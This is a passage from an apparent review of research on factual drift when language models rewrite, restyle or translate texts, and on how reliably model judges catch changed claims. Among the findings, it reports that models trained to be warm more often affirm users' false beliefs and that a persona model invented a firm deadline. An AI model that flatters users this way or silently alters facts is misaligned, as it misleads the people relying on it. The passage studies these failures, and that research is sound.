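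Length may explain some of the contrast. The stories averaged 194 words and the summaries 304, and shortening a text can remove an actor or a cause. The story prompt also contained slightly conflicting instructions, which were to invent no facts but to write in a style vivid enough to illustrate in four storyboard images.

### When a viewpoint justifies a change

Park and colleagues asked the judges to decide first whether a distortion had occurred. If it had, the judges then decided whether it was a natural consequence of the narrator's perspective or would mislead any reader about what happened and who was responsible. A victim's account could leave out things the victim couldn't have known, and could add feelings. No narrator was allowed to change who did what to whom, or what caused what.

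By this test, the office manager may leave out the other offices' results but may not present the trial's average as a personal saving. The distinction helps an evaluator judge whether the rewriter followed its instructions. It matters less to a reader with a draughty building, who needs the insulation caveat even if the manager would naturally leave it out. A warranted omission is still factual drift, so an evaluator should include it in the total and label it as warranted.

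In ReTold-2k, the judges accepted about a third of all the distortions they detected. They accepted more than half of the omissions but less than 4 percent of the faded causes. The low rate for faded causes is weak evidence of what the judges thought, because the instructions told them not to accept such changes.

Summaries have no narrator, so every distortion in a summary counted as unwarranted. This standard was stricter for summaries than for stories, but the stories still had far more accountability distortions.

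### Counts that need no judge

Park and colleagues also ran software that uses grammar and fixed patterns to identify dates, places, passive verbs and similar features. It can't determine whether a change is justified, but its results don't depend on a model's judgment.

| Measure | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs in the passive | 11.4% | 6.5% |
| Verbs in the passive with no agent named | 9.6% | 5.9% |
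| Causal connectives per 100 words | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Attributions per 100 words | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Article's time expressions that survive | 51% | 22% |
| Time expressions that are not in the article | 12% | 66% |
| Article's places that survive | 56% | 32% |
| Places that are not in the article | 15% | 16% |

The loss of causal connectives fits the judges' findings about Causal Fading, but the data on passive verbs doesn't fit their finding that more actors vanished in the stories. Agentless passives are the classic way of hiding who did something, yet the stories had fewer of them than the summaries or the original articles (11.6 percent).

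One story shows how both can be true. The article reported that a man had persuaded his former partner to come to his home and had then allegedly raped her. In the neutral observer's version, the two were talking and "it escalated into an alleged sexual assault". The quoted clause is in the active voice, but its subject is the conversation rather than the man.

The prompt may have caused much of the high figure for new time expressions. Every story had to open with a year and month in digits, such as 2020-12, a format news articles seldom use. At 0.94 time expressions per 100 words, the average story had only about 1.8, so if the software counted the opening date, that date alone could be more than half the total. The matching was also literal, so a reworded date or place counted as a loss.

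### Stories that contradict nothing

When a story leaves out who did something, a check for contradictions can easily miss the omission. Park and colleagues compared 1,445 stories about harmful events, from financial fraud to massacres, with their source articles claim by claim. In 562 of the stories, nothing contradicted the article, but at least one judge found an accountability distortion in 34.0 percent of these, or about 191.

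Two judges agreed on such a distortion in only 27 stories (4.8 percent), which makes the larger figure of 191 hard to interpret. Results for stories about neutral events, such as trade and sport, suggest that many of the single-judge detections were minor or mistaken. Of the 209 neutral stories with no contradictions, 24.9 percent had a detected accountability distortion, though there was usually little blame to assign, and the two judges agreed on a distortion in only three.

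Still, the 27 stories are enough to show that a text can pass a contradiction check while misrepresenting who was responsible. A support checker would pass such a story too, because "the army burned the village" entails "the village burned". Only the reverse check, which tests whether the story supports the article's claims, would detect that the army is missing.

### Which way the blame moved

Of the accountability distortions that concerned the perpetrator and had a clear direction, 67.4 percent understated the perpetrator's responsibility. The table gives the number of detections for five of the 12 narrators.

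| Narrator | Lightened responsibility | Increased responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral observer | 35 | 2 |
| Rescuer | 67 | 14 |
| Perpetrator | 165 | 72 |
| Victim | 65 | 58 |
| Bereaved family member | 30 | 44 |

Park and colleagues describe the neutral observer as the most lenient narrator. Its distortions leaned the most toward leniency, but they were not the most numerous. Each of the 12 narrators had about the same number of articles, and the perpetrator's stories produced nearly six times as many detections as the neutral observer's. A reader who wants an accurate account of who was to blame is still better off with the neutral observer.

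The categories also partly explain the overall tilt towards perpetrators. Removing an actor or loosening a causal link will usually make someone look less responsible, while new accusations against the perpetrator would often fall under Invented Addition, which this tally leaves out. The two-thirds figure is therefore weak evidence that models favour perpetrators in general. The differences between narrators are more informative, since the same categories apply to all of them. Only the bereaved narrators clearly increased the blame more often than they reduced it.

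### Disagreement about what is warranted

Three researchers from the team independently relabelled 50 cases on which the model judges had disagreed. In 32 of these, the judges had disagreed about whether a distortion had occurred. The researchers were unanimous on 13 of the 32, with a kappa of 0.38. In the other 18, the judges had agreed that a distortion had occurred but not on whether the viewpoint justified it. The researchers were unanimous on only two of the 18, with a kappa of −0.07, slightly worse than chance.

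| Researcher | Warranted | Not warranted | No distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| A2 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| A3 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

These 18 cases were a small sample and the hardest in the collection, so the kappa doesn't measure how well people would agree on a typical story. But one researcher accepted almost everything that another rejected, even though both had helped to define the test. A score for "unwarranted drift" therefore depends heavily on whose standard it uses. Park and colleagues publish every judge's verdict separately instead of taking a majority vote, so others can see how much a result depends on the judge.

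They also report that the model judges disagreed on 65.9 percent of the accountability judgments involving the perpetrator and on only 2.7 percent of the rest, and they conclude that the judges disagree most where the decision is hardest. Part of the gap probably arises because detections are rare, as it did with Priest's auditors. A judge must detect a distortion before recording whose responsibility changed, so the many cases in which both judges found nothing would fall into the second group and lower its disagreement rate.

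### Answering from scratch in a voice

When a model answers a question in a particular voice without a plain answer to work from, the voice can influence which facts the answer includes. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, gave eight models instructions such as "Please be expert in your response" and compared the answers with neutral ones of about the same length.

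They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to compare the content of one small model's answers more closely. It matched the points in 500 pairs of expert and neutral answers and listed those that appeared in only one answer of a pair.

| Task | Points found only in the expert answer, average per pair |
|---|---|
| Processing a supplied text | 0.36 |
| Answering questions about a supplied passage | 0.46 |
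| Eight more open topics | 1.10 to 3.12 |

The new points included further causes, alternative methods, implementation steps, risks and caveats. Many would help readers, but an evaluator comparing the expert answer with the neutral one would have to count them as additions. The "friendly" instruction mostly added expressions of concern, good wishes and follow-up questions, few of which are claims.

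Cho and colleagues compared the expert answers to each question with a single neutral answer and did not report how much two neutral answers differ. Without that resampling baseline, it is unclear how many of the 3.12 points came from the word "expert". Open questions would produce more differences under any instruction. The results for tasks with a supplied text are more useful, because they include random variation and are still below half a point per answer. This is encouraging for persona rewriting, where the model also works from a text, though those answers may have differed less only because they were shorter.

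In one of their examples, a change of voice introduced a false premise. A user remarked that the teacher should give the class more time for an assignment. A model the researchers had trained to sound both professional and friendly replied that "the current deadline is firm" and suggested discussing any extenuating circumstances with the instructor. The user had never said the deadline was firm. An official might say so, and the model seems to have adopted that claim along with the official tone.

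### Different facts, similar accuracy

A persona can also change an answer's content with little effect on its accuracy. In *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), three models wrote encyclopedia articles from memory as a neutral scientific writer, a left-leaning writer and a conservative writer. The researchers compared articles on the same subjects by counting words from politically relevant lists, and separately checked claims against Wikipedia.

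The left-leaning persona's articles on Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per 1,000 words of content than the conservative persona's, which favoured the language of development. The left-leaning persona's articles on the US civil rights movement gave more space to grassroots organisers, while the conservative persona's centred on established institutions. The political differences largely disappeared in articles on ancient Babylon, the neutral comparison topic. Across the main topics, 37 of 648 comparisons remained significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

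Precision, the share of checkable claims that Wikipedia supported, differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between any two personas writing about the same topic with the same model. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that persona changes what an article says, "not how often it is right". That is fair as a broad description, but average precision was between 93.7 and 99.4 percent. Errors were so rare that a 3.6-point gap can mean a much higher error rate for one persona than another.

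Their measure also leaves out claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts. And word counts can't distinguish a change of facts from a change of vocabulary, since "plunder" and "trade" may describe the same shipment. Even so, the study shows why a truth check can't replace a comparison of claims. Two articles could each be 98 percent accurate but share few facts, for example, if one covered the organisers and the other covered the institutions.

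### Models trained to be warm

A developer can also train a voice into the model itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to give warmer responses and compared each with its original version (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, *Nature*, April 2026). The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks, with the largest increases when users expressed vulnerability. The warm models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026).

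The Oxford Internet Institute (2026) describes a case in which most models correctly dismiss the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm model may call it "an interesting response" and treat it as plausible.

Rewriting was part of the training. An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes the prompt for making existing answers warmer, with an instruction to preserve all factual details. An evaluator could measure drift in those rewrites in the usual way, but the published error rates are for the trained models' answers to new questions, which they produced without an original answer to work from.

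Those rates use the truth as the reference, so they can't be read as rates of factual drift. An increase in the error rate is also a net figure, because answers that the warm model got right for the first time cancel out some of those it newly got wrong:

> increase in error rate = share that went from right to wrong − share that went from wrong to right

An increase of 10 points therefore means that at least 10 percent of the answers went from right to wrong. It doesn't measure how many answers stayed correct but lost a caveat or gave different reasons for the same conclusion. Measuring those changes would require comparing the claims in the two models' answers and subtracting the resampling baseline.

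## Rewriting a rewrite: how drift accumulates

Many answers are rewritten more than once. One tool might summarise the heat-pump answer, a second might put the summary into a company's tone of voice, and a third might quote the result in a briefing. Each tool receives only the version before it, so it can't restore a caveat that an earlier tool dropped or detect a claim that an earlier tool fabricated.

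Some systems also rewrite their own notes. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes an assistant whose memory is a summary that a model rewrites session after session. At session 8 the summary was 340 words long, and the user's favourite skincare brand appeared at word 136. By session 30 it had grown to 1,255 words, and the brand was at word 1,164. Over the next five sessions every rewrite exceeded the word limit, so the system cut off the end, and the brand disappeared. By session 50 the only remaining line about skincare was about a niece called Olivia.

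### Comparing with the first text

An evaluator can compare each version with the one just before it or with the original. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, calculate similarity scores both ways and call them stepwise and cumulative. Measuring factual drift requires the cumulative comparison, because small changes can add up to a large one. In an example from Belem and colleagues, a radiology report stated that there "could be" tiny pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs). Repeated paraphrasing changed this to "may be present", which looks harmless, and then to "are present", which presents a possible finding as a definite one.

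Stepwise checks also miss claims that an earlier rewrite invented. If one rewrite adds the heating engineer's career and the next repeats it, the second has perfect claim support when measured against the first.

In other cases, a stepwise check exaggerates drift. When Geng and colleagues had a small model repeatedly rephrase "We begin with a prologue", it alternated between "begin" and "start", so every step changed the text, but every second version was identical to the original.

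### A simple model of retention

Suppose every claim has the same chance *r* of surviving each pass, whatever happened in earlier passes. After *n* passes:

> expected claim retention = *r*ⁿ

If *r* is 0.95, retention is 77 percent after five passes, 60 percent after ten and 36 percent after 20. Five passes would leave the eight-claim heat-pump answer with about six claims on average. If the claims also survive independently, the chance that all eight remain after five passes is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13 percent.

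Real chains of rewrites can level off because some claims are more likely to survive than others. Suppose half of an answer's claims always survive and the other half each have a 90 percent chance of surviving each pass. The first pass keeps 95 percent of the claims on average. After 20 passes, 56 percent remain on average, compared with 36 percent if every claim had a 95 percent chance in each pass, because the remaining claims are increasingly the ones that always survive. A chain also levels off if it reaches wording that the model no longer changes.

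Losses grow faster than the formula predicts if later passes are harsher than earlier ones. For example, the assistant's word limit caused the loss of a fact that had survived for 30 sessions. A new style instruction at each step could also increase losses by affecting claims that the previous instruction left alone.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, ran chains of edits long enough to compare with this formula. They had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields in pairs of steps that should cancel out, such as splitting a ledger by type of expense and merging it again. After each pair, a program scored how closely the result matched the original, so the score reflects both altered details and omissions. The predictions below apply the formula to the score after one pair.

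| Model | After one pair | After ten pairs, predicted | After ten pairs, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |

All four models did better than predicted. In a longer test, GPT-5.4 still scored 58.7 percent after 50 pairs, compared with about 5 percent under the formula, though its score was still falling. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had nearly equal scores at the start but finished 16 points apart, so a model's score after one rewrite doesn't reliably predict its score after many.

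About 80 percent of the loss came from single pairs of edits that lowered a document's score by at least ten points, so the decline was less smooth than the averages suggest. GPT-5.4 had no such drop in 45 percent of its chains. An evaluator should therefore report the spread of results as well as the average. Current models probably lose less, since scores after ten pairs rose from 14.7 percent for GPT-4o to 71.5 percent for GPT-5.4, which came out 16 months later.

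### Certainty over five paraphrases

Belem and colleagues had five models paraphrase human-written sentences and then paraphrase their own output, for five passes in all. They compared every version with the original. For scientific findings, most shifts in certainty happened in the first pass, and the rates then levelled off. For chest X-ray reports, upward shifts kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the sentences after one pass and 40 percent after five. Downward shifts hardly increased for any model.

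Even the X-ray figure grew more slowly than a constant rate would imply. If each pass had strengthened 20 percent of the sentences not yet affected, the total after five passes would have been 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). Half of the sentences already sounded certain, so they could not become much stronger.

The two kinds of text may differ in drift because one contains more hedging. The X-ray sentences had 4.84 words or phrases expressing uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings, so there were more hedges for repeated paraphrasing to weaken. Belem and colleagues present this as a possible contributor, because the texts differ in many other ways.

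In the two models the researchers examined closely, X-ray sentences that had come to sound more certain than the originals rarely lost that extra certainty in later rewrites, while those that had come to sound less certain were more likely to switch direction. One reason may be that once a hedge is deleted, nothing in the text shows that it was there. Embedding similarity to the originals stayed high throughout, so a similarity check would have given little warning.

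### A hundred translations

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested how far a text drifts through repeated translation. They used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. The originals were book summaries, film scripts and BBC news articles of 100 to 200 words. They scored the English versions with FActScore, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge and the original text, instead of Wikipedia, as the reference. The score measures how many of the claims in a translated version are supported by the original, so it doesn't show how many of the original's claims were lost.

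In one chain through Thai, the original article was about a lorry driver who had to pay a fine after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. By round 10, a bus had received a $50,000 fine after a large rock fell from it. By round 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock, and there had been an explosion. The number 50,000 stayed in the text through all 100 rounds, so a number check that ignored the currency would have detected no error.

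The choice of language made a large difference. For news articles, support fell roughly four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. French, German and Dutch, which share an alphabet with English, did best. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the other languages did worse because models have seen less training text in them. But French is also more similar to English than Thai is, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

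Longer chains lost more facts. When each round passed through French and Thai, with a randomly chosen model for each translation, only 6.3 percent of the facts had support after ten rounds. Adding Chinese and German lowered this to 5.4 percent, but it also raised the number of translations from 30 to 50, so the comparison doesn't show that a greater variety of languages makes each translation worse. Both chains ended at about 4 percent.

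Rephrasing in English is closer to ordinary restyling. In a smaller test, the models had to rephrase 30 news articles repeatedly while preserving their full meaning. Support also fell in this test, more steadily than the word-overlap scores, and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds.

### Where the wording settles

Repeated rewriting can also push texts towards a particular tone or length. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models, starting from 20 human-written texts. The models had to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers measured toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length, and fitted a straight line for each:

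> final value = *I* + *s* × starting value

If *s* is between −1 and 1, running one chain after another leads towards a fixed point, a value that a further chain would leave unchanged:

> fixed point = *I* ÷ (1 − *s*)

If *I* is 90 words and *s* is 0.4, the fixed point is 150 words, and a 300-word text would shrink to 210 words after one chain and 174 after two. The closer *s* is to zero, the faster the length approaches the fixed point.

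The texts converged most strongly in toxicity, which moved towards almost none. Rephrasing caused weaker convergence than the two freer tasks and largely preserved the original range of positivity. GPT-3.5 shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them.

A strong pull in this sense means that the final value depends little on the starting value. Texts don't have to end up alike for this to hold, since it would also be true if the final values were scattered at random. With two of the Llama models, positivity ended up in two separate clusters, which a single fixed point can't describe. The method measures style, so a text could reach a stable tone and length while still losing claims.

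Wording may settle into a cycle. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase sentences 15 times and found that each version came to resemble the one two steps earlier, even when they alternated models or instructions. This could make drift level off. But Wang, Li and colleagues passed on the most probable of ten candidates at each step, which favours repetition. Geng and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 steps with ordinary random sampling, and about two thirds to three quarters of the chains were still producing new sentences in the last 50 steps. Neither study compared claims across versions, so the new sentences may have been harmless rewordings.

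### Facts lost in discussion

When several models discuss a question, they rewrite their own answers after reading the others'. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each of four models some of the facts about a news story or a moral dilemma from Reddit, along with a position to defend. The models then revised their views over three rounds. GPT-5 labelled the facts critical to the question in advance, then checked which of them each response still contained.

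The researchers measured retention with the Jaccard index:

> retention = (number of facts in both sets) ÷ (number of facts in either set)

For the group as a whole, the index compares the set of critical facts the models received with the set that at least one model still mentioned. GPT-5 looked only for facts on the original list, so the second set can't contain anything new, and the index equals claim retention.

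By the third round, groups had lost between 21.7 and 72.4 percent of the critical facts. The table shows retention for news stories when every model could read all the others' responses, alongside a prediction that assumes every round was as damaging as the first.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9% | 43.5% | 32.2% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.9% | 72.7% | 64.8% | 61% |
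| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 92.4% | 80.0% | 71.5% | 79% |

The simple formula is close for GPT-4.1 and Gemini but underestimates the loss for Qwen, which lost more in the second round than in the first.

Wan and colleagues also report losses of 60.5 to 84.8 percent for individual models, but these figures exaggerate forgetting. A model that starts with four facts, keeps them all and adds four more from the other models scores 4/8, because the index includes the new facts in the denominator.

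Most of the group's loss came with the discussion. Retention fell by 19.2 points when GPT-4.1 revised its responses to news stories for three rounds without reading any others, compared with 67.8 points in the full discussion. Some of the extra loss may be reasonable, since facts that supported a model's old position are less useful once it changes that position. The lost facts were also more specific than the surviving ones, averaging 2.33 against 2.73 on a five-point scale of abstraction.

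### The conflict over temperature

The evidence is mixed on whether a low temperature (less random word choice) reduces distortion in rewrites. Mohamed and colleagues tested several temperatures on French translation chains with Llama. At temperatures near zero, factual support dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at 1.0 it kept falling. But Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable word increased the distortion of certainty in single rewrites.

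Both results make sense if random sampling and a model's consistent tendencies cause different errors. Sampling sometimes picks an unlikely word that changes a fact, and each rewrite in a chain is another chance for this to happen. Always taking the most probable word prevents these errors, but if the most probable wording is more confident than the original, the model will strengthen the claim every time. Later rewrites then have little to change. Geng and colleagues found that chains without random sampling soon settled on one sentence or a short repeating cycle.

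Suppose that without random sampling, a model alters 12 percent of claims in the first pass and none afterwards, while with sampling it alters 10 percent of the remaining unaltered claims in every pass. Sampling produces slightly less drift after one pass, but after five passes the model has altered 41 percent of the claims with sampling and 12 percent without it.

This explanation is plausible but untested. Belem and colleagues used random sampling for their chains, and the factual score in the translation study may not change when a hedge is lost. A direct test would be to run the same texts through chains at both settings and score facts and certainty separately.

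## Whether model judges notice a changed claim

Researchers who study style have to hold the facts constant, so they often use a model judge to check each rewrite against its original and keep only the rewrites that pass as having the same meaning. Kaliutau cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues on manipulating judges through style, which used GPT-5's ratings and embedding similarity for this check.

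If the judge misses a changed claim, the experiment no longer measures the effect of style alone. Suppose a judge approves a confident rewrite that changes "would probably" to "will", and more people decide to buy a heat pump after reading it than after reading the original. Those readers may have responded to the stronger claim rather than to the tone.

Planted edits test a judge directly. The evaluator makes a known change to a text and checks whether the judge reports it.

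### The same edit in three settings

Kaliutau planted one edit in each of 80 passages written by language models. Forty edits changed how possible or necessary something was, such as "may" to "will". Another 29 changed a frequency or quantity, such as "some streams" to "all streams", and 11 changed precision, such as "roughly" to "exactly".

Four judges had to decide whether each edited passage preserved the original's meaning, and the right answer was always no. They judged each edit in three settings. In the first, the edited qualifier was the only change to the passage. In the second, Gemma 4 31B had also reworded everything except the edited sentence, which it copied exactly. The third used the same rewrites but added a checklist to the judge's instructions. The table gives the false approvals.

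| Judge | Edit alone | Edit in a wider rewrite | Same rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 (0%) | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 (0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 (0%) |

Some calls produced no usable answer, so the totals vary. Among passages with an answer in both settings, DeepSeek's false approvals rose by 60.0 percentage points in the wider rewrites, then fell by 76.0 with the checklist. Gemma's rose by 35.1 and fell by 54.5, Qwen's rose and fell by 34.2, and GLM's rose by 23.3 and fell by 24.0. Only three of the eight comparisons met the study's own standards for complete data and reliable controls, but the missing answers could not have changed the direction of any of the eight.

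A changed qualifier is probably easier to spot when the two texts are otherwise identical than when it is one of dozens of wording differences. Restyling an answer creates many such differences, so a judge that catches isolated edits may still be poor at checking restyled answers.

Gemma, which had also written the rewrites, was the most lenient judge in every setting. A preference for its own prose can't fully explain this, because Gemma approved 45 percent of the edits in passages it had not reworded.

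### Naming a change and approving it

One of DeepSeek's verdicts shows that a judge can report a change and still approve it. The original passage began "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the edit changed "often" to "always". DeepSeek rejected the edit when it was the only change, but approved the wider rewrite that included it, on the grounds that the "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" did not alter the overall meaning. With the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite and cited the change in frequency.

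With the checklist, judges had to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and cause, and distinguish what is possible from what is necessary. They also had to reject any version that added or dropped claims or changed certainty, even if the topic and gist matched. The checklist therefore combined a list of places to look with a stricter definition of sameness. The stricter definition seems to have changed DeepSeek's verdict on "always". Some of the other false approvals may also reflect a looser idea of "meaning", like that of some researchers who treat hedges as tone.

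But most of the judges' explanations contain no sign that the judge noticed the edit. Kaliutau checked whether the explanations for the 166 false approvals of wider rewrites contained the first word of the original wording and the first word of its replacement. Only 26 contained both, including 13 of Qwen's 27 and none of Gemma's 61.

The study used one rewriting model and one annotator to select the edits. Of the 24 rewrites that Kaliutau reviewed, 20 may also contain changes other than the planted one. A rewrite with two changed claims should be easier to reject than one with a single change, which makes the false approvals more worrying. But a judge using the checklist could have rejected a rewrite because of the other change and still missed the planted one.

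The biggest gap is that the study included no faithful full paraphrases, so it can't show how often the checklist makes judges reject good rewrites. A judge that rejected every reworded passage would score perfectly in the table's last column. For each passage, the judges also saw two much easier controls, one that differed from the original only in its heading and one that denied it outright. They approved 909 of 924 heading changes and rejected every denial. GLM rejected 4 of 78 heading changes without the checklist and 8 of 77 with it, a slight hint that a checklist can make a judge too strict.

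### Which changes judges miss

A useful judge has to react to real changes and ignore harmless ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured both abilities in seven judges. A model edited scientific claims, either to make them broader or stronger, or to change only their formatting, word order or formality. Three people labelled all 478 edits without knowing which sentence in each pair had been edited. The researchers used an edit only if at least two of the three agreed that it had the intended effect.

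The judges graded whether claims went beyond their evidence. Chen and colleagues set each judge's threshold so that its verdict stayed the same for at least 90 percent of the harmless edits. At these thresholds, the judges kept their verdicts for an average of 94.5 percent of harmless edits, but revised them for only 31.9 percent of real changes. The share of real changes that altered the verdict ranged from 9.3 percent for Llama 4 Scout to 56.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

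| Change to the claim | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring field | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | 37.9% |
| One observation presented as a general fact | 35.8% |
| Wider population | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | 21.0% |

Judges were worst at noticing a missing hedge, which is one of the changes that restyling is most likely to cause. But the judges were checking claims against evidence rather than an earlier version, so these figures don't measure how often judges catch factual drift. A judge could also notice that a claim had become stronger and still consider it justified. Comparing a claim directly with the original should be easier.

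The study also shows why people need to check edits that are meant to be harmless. Without that check, an evaluator would have penalised judges for noticing real changes. The model had padded some sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but add a claim. In a first batch of 46 padded sentences, most annotators judged that the padding had changed how much the sentence claimed in 67.4 percent of cases. Three revisions of the prompt didn't solve the problem. A program that screened out a fixed list of such phrases reduced the share to 10.9 percent, but the researchers still couldn't use padding because annotators disagreed too much about it.

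In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, asking models for accuracy led to broader conclusions. Chen and colleagues also suggest an explanation, which is that such a request makes models narrow the scope of their claims but state them more firmly. Their abstract presents this as a finding, but their section on the experiment lists both effects as not measured, so it is still a hypothesis.

### Separate and side-by-side grading

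Many evaluations have a judge grade each answer separately, which makes missing content hard to notice. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade Llama-3.1-8B's answers both separately and in pairs. Answers written under trivial restrictions scored 3.5 percent lower on average than unrestricted ones when graded separately, and 23.4 percent lower when graded in pairs. For one of the restrictions, a ban on bullet points, the gap was zero with separate grading and 12.9 percent with paired grading.

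Their explanation is that a short answer can be accurate and clear throughout without showing what a longer answer would have included. A fuller answer gives the judge something to compare the short one with. Graded separately, the unrestricted answers averaged 8.54 out of 10, and the averages for the restricted ones ranged from 7.94 to 8.54.

The two sets of instructions also differed. The separate grade averaged informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, while the side-by-side figure measured only comprehensiveness. A shorter answer can be just as clear, so including clarity makes the gap smaller. The side-by-side instructions also told the judge to "be discriminating" and reserved the lowest scores for brief or shallow answers. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference came from seeing both answers. Human raters found a 27.0 percent drop in comprehensiveness,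 which supports the larger figure, but they saw the answers in pairs too.

Side-by-side grading can also exaggerate irrelevant differences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave answers features that appealed to judges without improving quality. This reversed about 35 percent of side-by-side preferences, compared with 9 percent of separate scores. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found an 8.6-point advantage for the answer shown first. It still favours side-by-side questions over separate scores if the evaluator balances the order, as Belem and colleagues did by running each comparison both ways.

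Measuring factual drift requires giving the model judge both texts, telling it which is the original and asking whether their claims match. Asking it to rate an answer or pick the better of two doesn't measure drift. For example, a rewrite that corrects a mistake in the original could win a side-by-side comparison even though it changed a claim.

### Answers damaged by known amounts

Even a judge that can see the original may not measure the amount of factual drift accurately. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*. They took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia. A model paraphrased each answer faithfully, then wrote four more versions, each with more of the facts altered. In one answer, the date of the US Declaration of Independence changed from 4 July 1776 to 5 August 1776, and then to 1781.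 By the last version, the colonies had escaped Spanish rule instead of British.

Six judges compared every version with the reference answer and scored it from 1 to 5. The study also tested three scores based on splitting the text into claims and matching them. One used GPT-4o-mini for both steps, and the others used an open model for splitting and a small entailment model for matching. A score that fell perfectly in line with the damage would have a correlation of −1 with it.

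| Method | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Six model judges | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| Claim-based, GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claim-based, Gemma 3 12B and entailment model | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Claim-based, Llama 3.3 70B and entailment model | −0.83 | −0.94 |

The results for Llama 3.3 70B are the most useful because the researchers tested it both as a judge and with the text split into claims. As a judge, it had a linear correlation of −0.74 and a rank correlation of −0.86, and splitting the text improved both. The GPT-4o-mini score fell from about 1 for the faithful paraphrases to about 0.2 for the most damaged answers, close to the share of facts that the design left unchanged.

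The test favours methods that count claims, because each step changed another group of facts. A judge might reasonably care more about who ruled the colonies than about a date. In an answer about who breaks ties in the US Senate, most of the edits changed dates, numbers and legal references, and the answer was still the vice president. Whole-number scores from 1 to 5 also make small differences hard to rank.

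The edits were mostly to names, dates, quantities and descriptive phrases, so the results provide little evidence about changes to hedges. Correlation measures the trend over five versions, so a method could follow the trend well and still miss many individual edits.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

The correction given earlier for claim support also works for the share of rewrites that a judge flags as changed. Suppose a judge flags 12 percent of them. In tests on rewrites with known labels, it caught 90 percent of real changes and cleared 95 percent of faithful rewrites. The estimated true rate is:

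> true rate = (share flagged + share cleared − 1) ÷ (share caught + share cleared − 1)
>
> = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.85, or about 8 percent

Suppose 82 of 1,000 rewrites contain a changed claim. The judge correctly flags about 74 of them and wrongly flags about 46 of the 918 faithful rewrites, so more than a third of its 120 flags are false alarms.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model judges and calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. If the evaluator had estimated those rates from 100 changed and 100 faithful rewrites, the 95 percent interval for the example would be about 1.5 to 13 percent.

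Most of that uncertainty comes from the faithful rewrites, which are so common that a small error in the false-alarm rate has a large effect. The rule Lee and colleagues derive for dividing the test set would give about five faithful rewrites for every changed one. With a limited budget, it may be better to have people check rewrites instead of using the judge. If they checked 200 ordinary rewrites and found changes in 8 percent, the interval would be about 4 to 12 percent, narrower than the judge's.

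The correction assumes that the judge catches the same share of changed rewrites, and clears the same share of unchanged ones, in the test set as in the real collection, but the proportion of changed rewrites can differ between the two. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relied on this assumption when it used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, the model correctly identified 87.1 percent of the similar pairs and 96.8 percent of the dissimilar ones. The paper then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs.

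### Why easy planted edits give a low estimate

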